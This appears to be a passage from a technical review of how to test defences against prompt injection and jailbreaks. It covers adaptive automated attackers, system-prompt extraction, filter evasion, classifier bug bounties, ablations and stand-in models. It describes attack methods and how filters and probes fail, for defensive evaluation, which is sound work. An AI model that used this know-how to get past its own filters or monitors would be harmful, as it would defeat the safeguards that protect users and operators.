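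The third test comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). An automated attacker, in the role of the user, tried to extract three credentials from a system prompt. It made ten attempts in each round and built on the most successful. The attacker and the target model were both Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

None of the five single defences that relied on a model lost all three secrets in the first 25 rounds. In longer runs, every one of them did. An input filter failed in round 39, and security rules placed at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277. The only defence that held was an output filter, a piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It allowed no recorded leak in 15,000 attacks, whether alone or combined with the other defences. (The paper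 describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, so 15,000 is probably the number for each of those two set-ups.)

Part of that zero comes from how Deep and colleagues scored leaks. Their scorer checks for secrets and phrases copied word for word, which the filter also blocks. If the model gave a secret in an encoded form, both could miss it, and the attack would then count as a failure.

The researchers also removed the output filter from the full set of defences. In 5,000 attacks, 23 then leaked something, but none scored above 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30. So the remaining defences, which had each failed alone, together kept every secret from appearing word for word. The filter's measured contribution was to stop 23 minor leaks. That is a much smaller claim than the paper's conclusion that security boundaries must be in application code, though the conclusion may well be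 right for secrets with a known, fixed text. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends for checking such defences.

### Did the attackers have too much freedom?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a criminal might lack. The search-based attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario and had access to a filter's confidence score. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. A company whose attackers can send only one email could reasonably doubt that a 90% success rate applies to it.

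Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how difficult it is to break. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system is built, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret becomes known. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences are secure because breaking them would take an impossible amount of computing, but they do not count a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day.

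The results also suggest the attackers did not need all of this freedom. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. It succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full information.

AutoDojo provides separate evidence, since its attacker sees only successes. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker's success rate was 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. It fell to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues let the attacker see PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. They think the attacker focused on evading the filter and wrote injections that no longer persuaded the agent.

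An attacker's freedom still affects how badly a defence appears to fail. PIGuard cut successful attacks by 29% on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Nasr and colleagues' test, but by 91% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in AutoDojo, taking the higher rate in each arm. The models and tasks also differed, so the attackers cannot explain the whole gap. But Nasr and colleagues' search could tailor each injection to one user's request, while AutoDojo's had to find one text that worked across several requests. When Ma and colleagues relaxed that requirement, attack success against PIGuard in the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

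Ma and colleagues describe the stronger test as showing whether a defence can be broken in principle, and their own as a more practical estimate. A bank facing patient, well-funded criminals has reason to rely on the stronger test, but the more practical one is probably closer to the threat for an operator mainly worried about text planted on public web pages.

### Small and old targets

Many of the largest effects come from weak models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and two of the 2026 tests relied mainly on Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It is unclear whether a defence that fails on these models would also fail on a model that already ignores most injections.

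Ma and colleagues also tested a frontier model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The fixed attack succeeded against it less than 10% of the time with no defence and 0% of the time with PIGuard. AutoDojo then raised the rate with PIGuard to 8.2%, which Ma and colleagues point out is higher than the fixed attack's rate with no defence. This shows that the 0% result was misleading, but the comparison changes both the attack and the defence, so it doesn't measure how much PIGuard adds.

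Geng and colleagues tested a simple direct injection on several commercial models with no added defence. It succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5, 83% on Gemini 3 Pro and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deep and colleagues extracted all three secrets from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with no added defence, although Claude resisted for 300 rounds. Both results show that newer models had weaknesses for a defence to cover. Neither study tested a defence on those models, so we don't know whether any published defence would have covered those weaknesses.

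When researchers tested defences on more resistant models, the differences were again hard to detect. On GPT-5.4-mini, the better of AutoDojo's two attacks succeeded in 34 of 389 cases without a defence and in 20 with PIGuard. Treating the two groups as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and report no error bars. They say that a single success is enough to show what an attacker can do, and that they rely only on large gaps. This approach is sound for showing that a defence can fail, but it leaves few usable comparisons on models this resistant.

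## How should an adaptive test of a defence be designed?

An adaptive test should estimate how far a defence lowers the best success rate an attacker can reach. The earlier formula, V = B − D, assumes a fixed attack, but an attacker who adapts will usually choose a different attack when a defence is present. Let q be the attacker's budget, counted in attempts. Let B\*(q) be the highest success rate the attacker can reach within that budget with the defence off, and D\*(q) the highest with it on. Then

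V(q) = B\*(q) − D\*(q)

A blunt command may work best against the undefended model, while text that reads like an ordinary invoice may be best at getting past a filter. For a matched comparison, the tester therefore has to run the attacker's search twice, once without the defence and once with it, using the same starting attacks, attacking model and budget.

A search may miss the strongest attack, so the attack success rates measured with and without the defence are both lower bounds. The difference between them can therefore overstate or understate what the defence adds. It will probably overstate it if the search works less well against the defended system, where successes are rarer and the attacker has less to learn from. Testers can reduce this error with little extra work by also running the best attacks found against each system on the other, then using the higher success rate for each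 system.

The final attack success rates should come from fresh runs, because a search that keeps the best of many candidates selects partly for luck. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran four independent searches for each case and then tried each resulting injection six more times.

### Two defences that look the same

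Suppose a tester has 100 scenarios and a model that resists nearly all published attacks. These are invented results for defence X:

| Attacker | Defence off | Defence on | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Adapted to the bare model, then replayed | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Adapted separately in each arm | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

The static test shows no value for X because of the floor effect. Replaying attacks developed against the bare model overstates X's value by 10 points, because the attacker could not learn what X lets through. Adapting the attack only with the defence on, then comparing the result with the static baseline, understates the value. It gives 1% − 15%, or −14 points, which would mean that X helped the attacker.

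Defence Y has the same results in the first two tests:

| Attacker | Defence off | Defence on | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Adapted to the bare model, then replayed | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Adapted separately in each arm | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Y might be a filter that recognises a few phrases the attacker can drop without weakening the attack. Only the matched test distinguishes Y from X. There is also no ceiling effect, since 60% leaves plenty of room for a difference in either direction. Even so, 100 scenarios can't show that Y's value is exactly zero. If the two arms were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference between them would extend about 14 points either side.

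### Choosing the attacker

V(q) means little until the tester specifies the attacker, starting with what the attacker knows. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". In machine learning it has usually meant an attacker who knows the defence, and in computer security one who refines an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. An attacker can fit one meaning without the other. AutoDojo's attacker refines its injections without knowing which defence is running, whereas someone who reads a paper about a defence and writes a single injection knows the defence but doesn't refine the attack.

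A test can also vary whether the attacker knows the user's task. Hofer and colleagues compare injections tailored to one known request with universal injections, which have to work across many requests. On OpenAI's GPT-5, the average success rate was 4.5% for tailored injections and 4.7% for universal ones. But the universal injections succeeded at least once in 30% of the 80 cases, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. A test of universal attacks also needs tasks that the attacker didn't practise on. Universal injections developed on office, banking and chat tasks never worked on GPT-5 in travel tasks.

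The attacker's feedback can range from a count of successes to information from inside the defence. Ma and colleagues justify providing only the count with the example of an attacker who redirects payments and can count those that arrive but not the attempts that failed. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lets its automated attacker read a transcript of each attempt, including the agent's tool calls but not its hidden reasoning. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search the filter's confidence score.

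Counting attempts is a convenient way to measure budget, but it can mislead when a tester compares different attackers. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that one attempt by AutoPI takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, while three rival attackers take between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds once training is included. They therefore gave each attacker the same amount of computing in their main comparison. In a matched test of a defence, the attacker is the same in both arms, so equal attempts are usually fair. However, an attacker that trains in advance has to train separately for each arm, because its training helps it only in the arm it trained on.

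Human attackers make the two arms harder to match because someone who attacks both remembers what worked in the first. Randomly assigning each person to one arm, with equal time and prizes, would solve this but require more people. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system. They also advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand, since they are often best placed to find the weaknesses.

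An attacker that is too strong or too weak can hide a defence's value. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more knowledge, feedback and attempts than AutoDojo's attacker has, and their search reached the maximum success rate on two undefended models. AutoDojo's attacker seldom succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who raises the attack budget in steps and reports V(q) at each step is more likely to cover a range where the defence's effect can be measured.

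### Limits of automated attackers

Hofer and colleagues' results show that a measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's ability. Their most successful method was a search similar to Nasr and colleagues', in which one language model writes injections and another scores the results. Universal injections written by GPT-5 succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.7% for those written by the smaller GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5 was the target, the same change of attacker lowered the rate from 4.7% to 0.4%. A tester who used only the smaller model would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune.

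Some of the failures occurred because the attacking model refused to attack. In one set-up, 37% of GPT-5-mini's searches ended with an empty injection. In other cases it wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues reworded the attacker's instructions to present the work as a security assessment and changed the scoring, which cut all such failures from about 47% to 23%. Refusals are a particular problem in a matched test because an attacking model may refuse more often when its instructions describe a defence it has to evade, which would make the defence look more effective than it is. Testers should therefore count refusals in each arm.

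The scoring model was unreliable too. It missed no successful attacks, but only 29.4% of the attempts on GPT-5 that it rated as successful actually succeeded. A program checked the final results, so these errors didn't inflate the published success rates, but they did lead the search to pursue attacks that didn't work.

Giving an attacker more freedom can lower its success rate. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which the model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its search missed much stronger attacks that were available to it.

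### Checking that the attacker was strong enough

The simplest check on an adaptive attacker is to run it against a defence that others have already broken, or against an undefended model known to be vulnerable. The attacker should also do at least as well as the static attack. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attackers the same number of trial runs as AutoDojo, fewer than their designers had used. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four succeeded 23.1% of the time and the static attack 58.6%, so with so few runs none of the four was strong enough to test a defence.

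Using these four attacks anyway would have reversed the ranking of DataFilter and PIGuard. The highest success rate among them was 5.7% against DataFilter and 18.1% against PIGuard, giving defence values of 17.4 and 5.0 points. With the stronger attacks in the previous section, PIGuard had the higher value, 30.6 points to DataFilter's 25.2. Both comparisons gave the attacker the same budget in each arm, so matching budgets doesn't make up for a weak attacker.

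Another check is to plot the attack success rate against the attacker's budget. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, an attacker with a larger budget would do better. If it stays at zero, the system may be robust, or the search may never have found a first success to build on. If it levels off above zero, the attacker may have found the best attack or may be repeating one idea.

Comparing an attack with random guessing helps show whether its search is useful. Hofer and colleagues tested a method that uses the model's gradients to choose which parts of an injection to change. It succeeded about 25% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 33% when they replaced the gradients with random choices. The gradients weren't helping, so the failure of that attack would have been poor evidence that a system was robust.

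### Planting a weakness on purpose

None of these checks shows that the attacker could find an unknown weakness in the system under test. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed a more direct check for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They built a weakness into each defended classifier, then tested whether the attack from the defence's original evaluation could find it.

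In these evaluations, the attacker may alter a picture only within a small distance, ε, of the original. Zimmermann and colleagues generated randomly altered pictures, some well inside that limit and others exactly on it. They kept the network's internal layers and replaced its last layer with one that put the two groups in different classes. The original picture belonged to the first group, so every picture in the second was a successful attack. They built one such classifier for each test picture and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

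The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two themselves, using the test's results to decide where to look. In one case, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because of a programming error. With the error fixed and more attack steps, it found the weakness every time, and the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less. In the other case, the original attack had ignored the defence's detector.

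Detectors therefore need two tests. In the ordinary test, the planted attacks are ones that the detector lets through. But a detector built for another task may rarely flag anything, so an attacker could pass while ignoring the detector. In the inverted test, the attacker has to find an input that the detector does flag. An attacker that passes both tests has probably taken the detector into account.

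The planted weakness also has to be hard enough to find. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this difficulty with a random attacker that made about as many guesses as the real attack made queries. For one defence, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and a flawed evaluation passed. Another flawed evaluation passed because the attack worked but the researchers had given it the wrong target. A test can also be too hard. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences failed the test, though Zimmermann and colleagues suspect even better attacks exist in those cases. Failing the test means the original evaluation is poor evidence of the defence's strength, not that the defence is weak.

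A similar test could work for language-model agents. The tester could plant a weakness without telling the attacker, either by making a filter skip any text in one particular format or by training the agent to obey instructions in that format. The attacker would then run as usual, alongside a control that rewrites injections at random and gets the same number of attempts. If the attacker missed the planted weakness, its failure against the real defence would be little evidence that the defence works. If it found the weakness, the tester would know that it can find weaknesses of that kind, but not whether it can find others.

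### Thousands of successes, few techniques

An attacker can pass all these checks and still try only a narrow range of attacks, because a search rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked first. He et al. found signs of this in two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both practised on Qwen3-4B in 560 cases. PISmith broke 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

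He and colleagues then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and attacked them with three methods not used in training. With one type of training, the most successful method broke the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The copy trained on the larger collection was also easier to break in two of the other three set-ups.

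Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that those rates are 19 and 11 cases out of 40, and that the researchers had picked cases that simple attacks could already break. Treating the two groups as independent gives a p-value of about 0.1. The result is a reason to distrust large collections, but it doesn't establish that they make models weaker.

The injections themselves provide more direct evidence. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each one diverted the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after about 50 of its 250 training steps. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so a rephrased trick counts as new.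 PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own attacker, is rewarded for successes that its known strategies can't explain, and it scored about 0.60. The comparison favours PIPETTE somewhat, because its training used the same kind of score.

The successful attacks in the undefended arm of a test may all depend on one trick. A filter that recognises that trick would then appear very effective until an attacker tried something else. Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting technique coverage alongside the attack success rate. Their attacker, AutoPI, works through a published list of 34 techniques, and coverage is the share of these that produce at least one success. On Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the three rival attackers covered more than 65%. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same list. They tried to limit this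 advantage by labelling every attacker's injections from the text alone and by adding a measure of diversity that doesn't use the list.

Coverage can also change which defence looks best. ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system, defines a vulnerability as a combination of harm, method and setting. In ASPIRE results that Damianakis and Psounis cite, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting, but MELON removed a larger share of distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, against 12.5% for PIGuard). None of the three reduced the number of methods that worked at least once. A tester can make the same comparison by counting the methods that work in each arm of a matched test.

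### Removing one layer at a time

Most products combine several defences, and a low attack success rate against the whole system doesn't show which of them matter. An ablation removes one defence, lets the attacker search again, and compares the new success rate with that for the full system. The new search is essential because attacks developed against the full system may be worded to get past a filter in ways that make them less persuasive to the model. Reusing them after removing the filter would make the attacker look weaker than it is, and so understate what the filter adds.

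These invented rates are for a product with an input filter and a check on the agent's actions, with a separate search for each row:

| Layers switched on | Best attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Filter only | 30% |
| Action check only | 20% |
| Both | 18% |

Removing the filter from the full system raises the rate by only 2 points, and removing the action check raises it by 12. Removing both raises it by 42 points, far more than the sum of those two effects, because the layers stop many of the same attacks. The filter adds little while the action check works, but it lowers the rate by 30 points if the check fails or an operator switches it off.

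A tester can use the same four rates to check whether the layers fail independently. The filter alone halves the success rate, and the action check alone cuts it to a third. If the layers failed independently, both together would cut it to a sixth of the undefended rate, or 10%. The observed rate is 18%, which suggests that attacks that beat one layer are more likely than others to beat the other layer, or that the attacker has learned to beat both at once.

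With n layers, a tester needs n + 2 searches to cover the bare model, the full system and the removal of each layer, but 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For four layers, that is 6 searches compared with 16. Layers that do similar jobs should also be tested as a pair, since removing only one may have no visible effect. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several guardrails in combination, but their main experiments tested each defence in isolation, so those experiments don't show how much each layer added to a combination.

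### Fewer attempts and less knowledge

Anthropic's point that real attackers have fewer attempts and less knowledge also applies to AutoPI, which knows the user's exact request. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their success rates don't estimate the risk in real use. Such tests probably overstate how often attacks will succeed, but they don't necessarily overstate what a defence adds, because a weaker attacker succeeds less often both with and without the defence.

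A limit on attempts can make a defence more valuable. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attack succeeds or someone notices a failed one. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability c, the attacker's overall chance of success is

s / (s + (1 − s)c)

In the September coding test, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in about 91% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 without the probes and 18% with them. If nobody ever notices a failure, the attacker eventually succeeds with or without the probes, so they add nothing. If one in ten failures leads to capture, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 99% without the probes and 69% with them, a reduction of 30 points. If the first failure ends the attack, the reduction is 73 points. This calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which isn't true in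 real scenarios, but it shows why a description of the threat should include the operator's ability to notice failures.

An attacker may be able to practise where the victim can't see. Anyone can buy access to a commercial agent, refine an injection on a private account and send the victim only the finished version. The provider might notice, but the victim would see a single attempt. This is harder with a company's internal agent, whose tools and instructions outsiders don't know. Practising on a different model may be a poor substitute. Injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on Qwen3-4B with a gradient method succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they still worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models.

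Not knowing the user's request may also hinder an attacker less than it seems, since universal injections did as well on average as tailored ones in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Testers can measure these differences instead of guessing how much to discount a result. They could run two matched tests that each allow a single attempt on the real target, but let the attacker practise on a private copy of the product in only one of them. An operator could then use the result from the test closer to its own situation.

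## Can a deliberately weakened model show what a defence adds?

A stronger attacker raises the baseline, but strong attackers are expensive and may still fail against the most resistant models. A tester can also raise the baseline by weakening the model. If the model obeys nearly every attack, the results show what the defence catches, because the model itself resists so little. With a resistant model, the perfect filter P and the useless filter N both scored 0 successful attacks out of 300, but with a model that always obeys, P would score 0 and N would score 300.

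### Choosing a stand-in

For jailbreaks, the closest stand-in is a helpful-only model, which the developer trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. It has roughly the same knowledge and skill as the deployed model, so it should carry out a complicated attack about as well. Developers rarely let outsiders use these models, because the models answer dangerous questions. Helpful-only models may also be less useful for testing prompt injection. Refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring an instruction in a web page are different skills, so a model that lacks the first could still have the second. A tester would need to check that injections succeed more often against the helpful-only model than against the deployed one.

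Anyone can use an older or smaller model instead, but it may lack the skill an attack requires. Some jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that a small model can't work out what it means. The attack then fails even though the filter missed it, so the filter looks better than it would with a more capable model behind it.

A developer can also run the deployed model without its safety prompt, the part of the system prompt with instructions for handling attacks. The model itself doesn't change, but more attacks get past it, leaving more for any remaining defence, such as a filter, to stop. This works only if the resistance came from the prompt, because if it came from training, the baseline attack success rate will stay near zero.

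A scripted stand-in is a short program, with no language model, that carries out the attacker's task whenever the planted text reaches it. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It suits a check on an agent's actions, because the script can propose the harmful action directly and the tester can see if the check blocks it. Apollo Research's test of auto mode, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, worked similarly. A script is less suitable for testing an input filter against an adaptive attacker. The attacker could get past the filter with text so vague that no real model would act on it, and the attack would still count as a success.

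### What a 90% catch rate leaves out

Suppose a filter either blocks an attack or passes it on unchanged. The attack then succeeds only if the model would follow it and the filter misses it:

breach rate = P(model follows the attack) × P(filter misses it, given that the model follows)

P(model follows the attack) is the baseline, B. The relative reduction is therefore one minus the filter's miss rate among the attacks that the deployed model follows. Testing the filter with a stand-in model that follows every attack measures its miss rate among all the attacks in the set. The two miss rates are equal only if the filter misses the same share of the attacks that the deployed model follows as of those it ignores.

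They can be far apart. In this invented example, a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a strong model and to a filter:

| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model follows | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Strong model resists | 896 | 94 | 990 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

With a weakened model that follows all 1,000 attacks, the filter cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10%, a 90% reduction. With the strong model, it cuts the rate from 1.0% to 0.6%, a 40% reduction and a defence value of 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying the strong model's 1.0% baseline by the filter's overall miss rate of 10% would predict a breach rate of 0.1%, a sixth of the true figure.

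Ten attacks are too few to measure the 40% catch rate precisely, and its exact 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. They are still enough to rule out a rate of 90%, because a filter that caught 90% of attacks of this kind would catch four or fewer in only about one of every 7,000 ten-attack tests.

The weakened model does provide a reliable upper limit on breach rates. An attack that the filter stops cannot breach any model behind it, so on these 1,000 attacks no filtered model's breach rate can exceed 10%. If the filter's overall miss rate is m and a model's baseline breach rate is B, the filter must reduce that model's successful attacks by at least 1 − m/B. For a model with a 50% baseline, that is a reduction of at least 80%. For the strong model, the formula guarantees no reduction, because the filter's 100 misses could include all ten attacks the model follows or none of them. To guarantee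 even a halving of a 1% baseline, a filter could miss at most 0.5% of all the attacks.

The same problem arises when a developer publishes results for the model and the filter separately. OpenAI, for example, runs the evaluations in its GPT-5.5 Instant system card without system-level safeguards. That gives readers a baseline, but multiplying it by a filter's overall miss rate gives the combined failure rate only if the model and the filter fail independently.

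A more direct method is to collect the attacks that beat the undefended strong model and pass only those through the filter. That requires a few dozen successful attacks. If the tester can't find that many, they could use a series of increasingly resistant models and see whether the filter's catch rate falls along the series. A steady catch rate would make it more reasonable to extend the result to the strongest model. Anthropic's probes removed about 70% of successful attempts on both Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in July 2026, but the later test on Sonnet 5 showed that a rate that is steady across some models may not hold for others.

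### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented jailbreak filters, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the filters on synthetic examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it.

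In both main tests, the classifiers guarded ordinary safety-trained models, not helpful-only ones: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public bug bounty and a newer version of it in the automated tests. Sharma and colleagues used helpful-only models to generate training examples, discard attacks that didn't work and set the grading standard.

For the bounty, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the average helpful-only answer to the same question. None of the 113 reports achieved this on all ten questions. This is good evidence that the guarded system was hard to break, although it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. But the bounty did not include a model without the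 classifiers, so its results can't be used to calculate a defence value.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts on several versions of the system:

| Model and classifiers | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model, no classifiers | about 14% |
| Input classifier added | 2% |
| Input and output classifiers added | 0.5% |

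The two classifiers together had a defence value of about 13.5 points and removed about 96% of the successes. Safety training had lowered the rate by only about 2 points, so weakening the model hardly changed the baseline. The helpful-only model's 16% is surprisingly low for a model trained to answer everything. Sharma and colleagues think participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so that a full answer no longer contained the forbidden information. Participants had also written the prompts for a system with classifiers. They would probably have found better attacks if the classifiers had been off from the start, so the replay probably understates both the baseline and the classifiers' value.

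The automated test had a much higher baseline. It used 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, made with techniques that the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' training. The researchers discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This removed attacks that were unlikely to work on any model, without selecting those that happened to beat the target. The remaining attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the safety-trained model and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers on. The defence value was therefore at least 81 percentage points on the protected model itself, and the researchers did not need a stand-in to measure it. However, the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who could revise them would probably have done better.

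Using a helpful-only model as the baseline can also distort a result. Sharma and colleagues sketch what their bounty results could mean for someone attempting a scientific process with many steps. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a helpful-only model's advice. With the guarded system, they assume the attacker gets equally good advice for 60% of steps and half as much detail for the rest, which succeed 50% of the time. The average chance of success per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing 50 steps falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%.

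The comparison is meant as an illustration, not a forecast, since real steps aren't independent and people can recover from mistakes. But the difference it shows includes anything the model's safety training contributed, as well as the effect of the classifiers. To isolate what the classifiers add, the baseline would have to be the safety-trained model.

### A new target for each new classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of these filters with human red-teamers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

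| Classifier system | Model it guarded | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, then a probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

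The number of jailbreaks per thousand queries fell from 0.019 for the oldest system to 0.005 for the newest. But the guarded model also changed, so a more resistant model could have contributed to the fall. Cunningham and colleagues say the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 probably matters little, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That finding came from replaying bounty prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safety training did little to stop them. It is weaker evidence about later models, whose training may stop more attacks.

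The counts are also small. If the oldest and newest systems had the same underlying rate, there would be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 high-risk jailbreaks found across the two. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems.

The red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, one that did so for its successor and none for the last two systems. This favours the newer designs, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Neither this bounty nor the earlier one tested a system without classifiers, so the results rank whole systems and don't measure what each classifier added.

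The newest system would be difficult to test on a weakened model because its probe reads the internal activity of the model it guards, Sonnet 4.5. For suspicious exchanges, the probe supplies 55% of the final score. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 would require training a new probe, so the tester would be measuring a different defence.

### Defences that work through the model

A protective system prompt has the same problem in a more extreme form. It doesn't block anything itself, so there is no separate miss rate to measure. Its whole effect is to change how likely the model is to follow an attack:

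V = P(model follows without the prompt) − P(model follows with it)

Both probabilities depend on the model. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, for example, Spotlighting helped far more on GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A helpful-only model might follow a protective instruction more faithfully than the deployed model, because its developer trained it to follow instructions. Or it might prioritise the user's harmful request over the protective instruction. Neither result would show how the instruction affects the deployed model.

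The same objection applies to defences that train the model to resist attacks, and to filters that add a warning instead of blocking the text. For all of these, the tester has to use the deployed model and either find better attacks or measure small changes in its output probabilities.

An input filter that runs separately from the model gives the same result on the same text whichever model is behind it, so it is the best candidate for testing on a stand-in model. An output classifier is a less clear case because the answers it classifies come from the model. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs partly on a helpful-only model's answers, so a helpful-only target would produce the kind of text the classifier had learned to recognise. A test on that target could easily overstate how well the classifier works.

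### Do attacks that beat the model also beat the filter?

A model and a filter may fail on the same attacks because they have learned to react to the same signs. Developers train models to ignore text that looks like an attack and train filters to flag it, so subtle attacks may get past both. This happens in the invented example, where the filter caught 90% of all attacks but only 40% of those that the strong model followed. The overlap might be worse when the filter is built from the model it guards. For the bounty, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model being guarded.

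Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence about the failures that detectors share. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming with a probe and two external classifiers of different sizes. The larger classifier's scores agreed more closely with the smaller classifier's than with the probe's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers, even though a probe takes almost no compute to run. All three detectors were trained on similar data, so the probe's access to the model's internal activity probably gave it information that the others lacked. But this comparison between detectors doesn't show how often a detector misses the attacks that the model itself fails to refuse, which is the figure the decomposition needs.

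A weakened model can also understate a filter's value. Some attacks rely on elaborate role-play or heavy repetition, which can make them easy for a filter to spot. If most of the attacks that work on the strong model are of this kind, the filter will catch a larger share of them than of the whole set. In the invented example, a filter with the same 90% catch rate could have caught all ten attacks that worked on the strong model, for a true reduction of 100%.

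Disguising a jailbreak to get it past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A script that counts every attack the filter misses as a full success would therefore overstate the harm. However, the loss of accuracy varies a lot between attacks, and they expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

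Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier did better on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the unfamiliar attacks damaged the model's answers more, and damaged answers looked more suspicious. If so, the classifier is most likely to miss the fluent, accurate answers that would help an attacker most. A small stand-in model, which writes worse answers, would then make the classifier look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly. They also note that the techniques were new only to the input classifier, so there was no strong reason to expect the output classifier to do worse.

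Tests of the same defences on different models show how much the choice of target can matter. Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attack against PIGuard, a filter, and DRIFT, which restricts an agent to actions planned from the user's request:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 9.0% |

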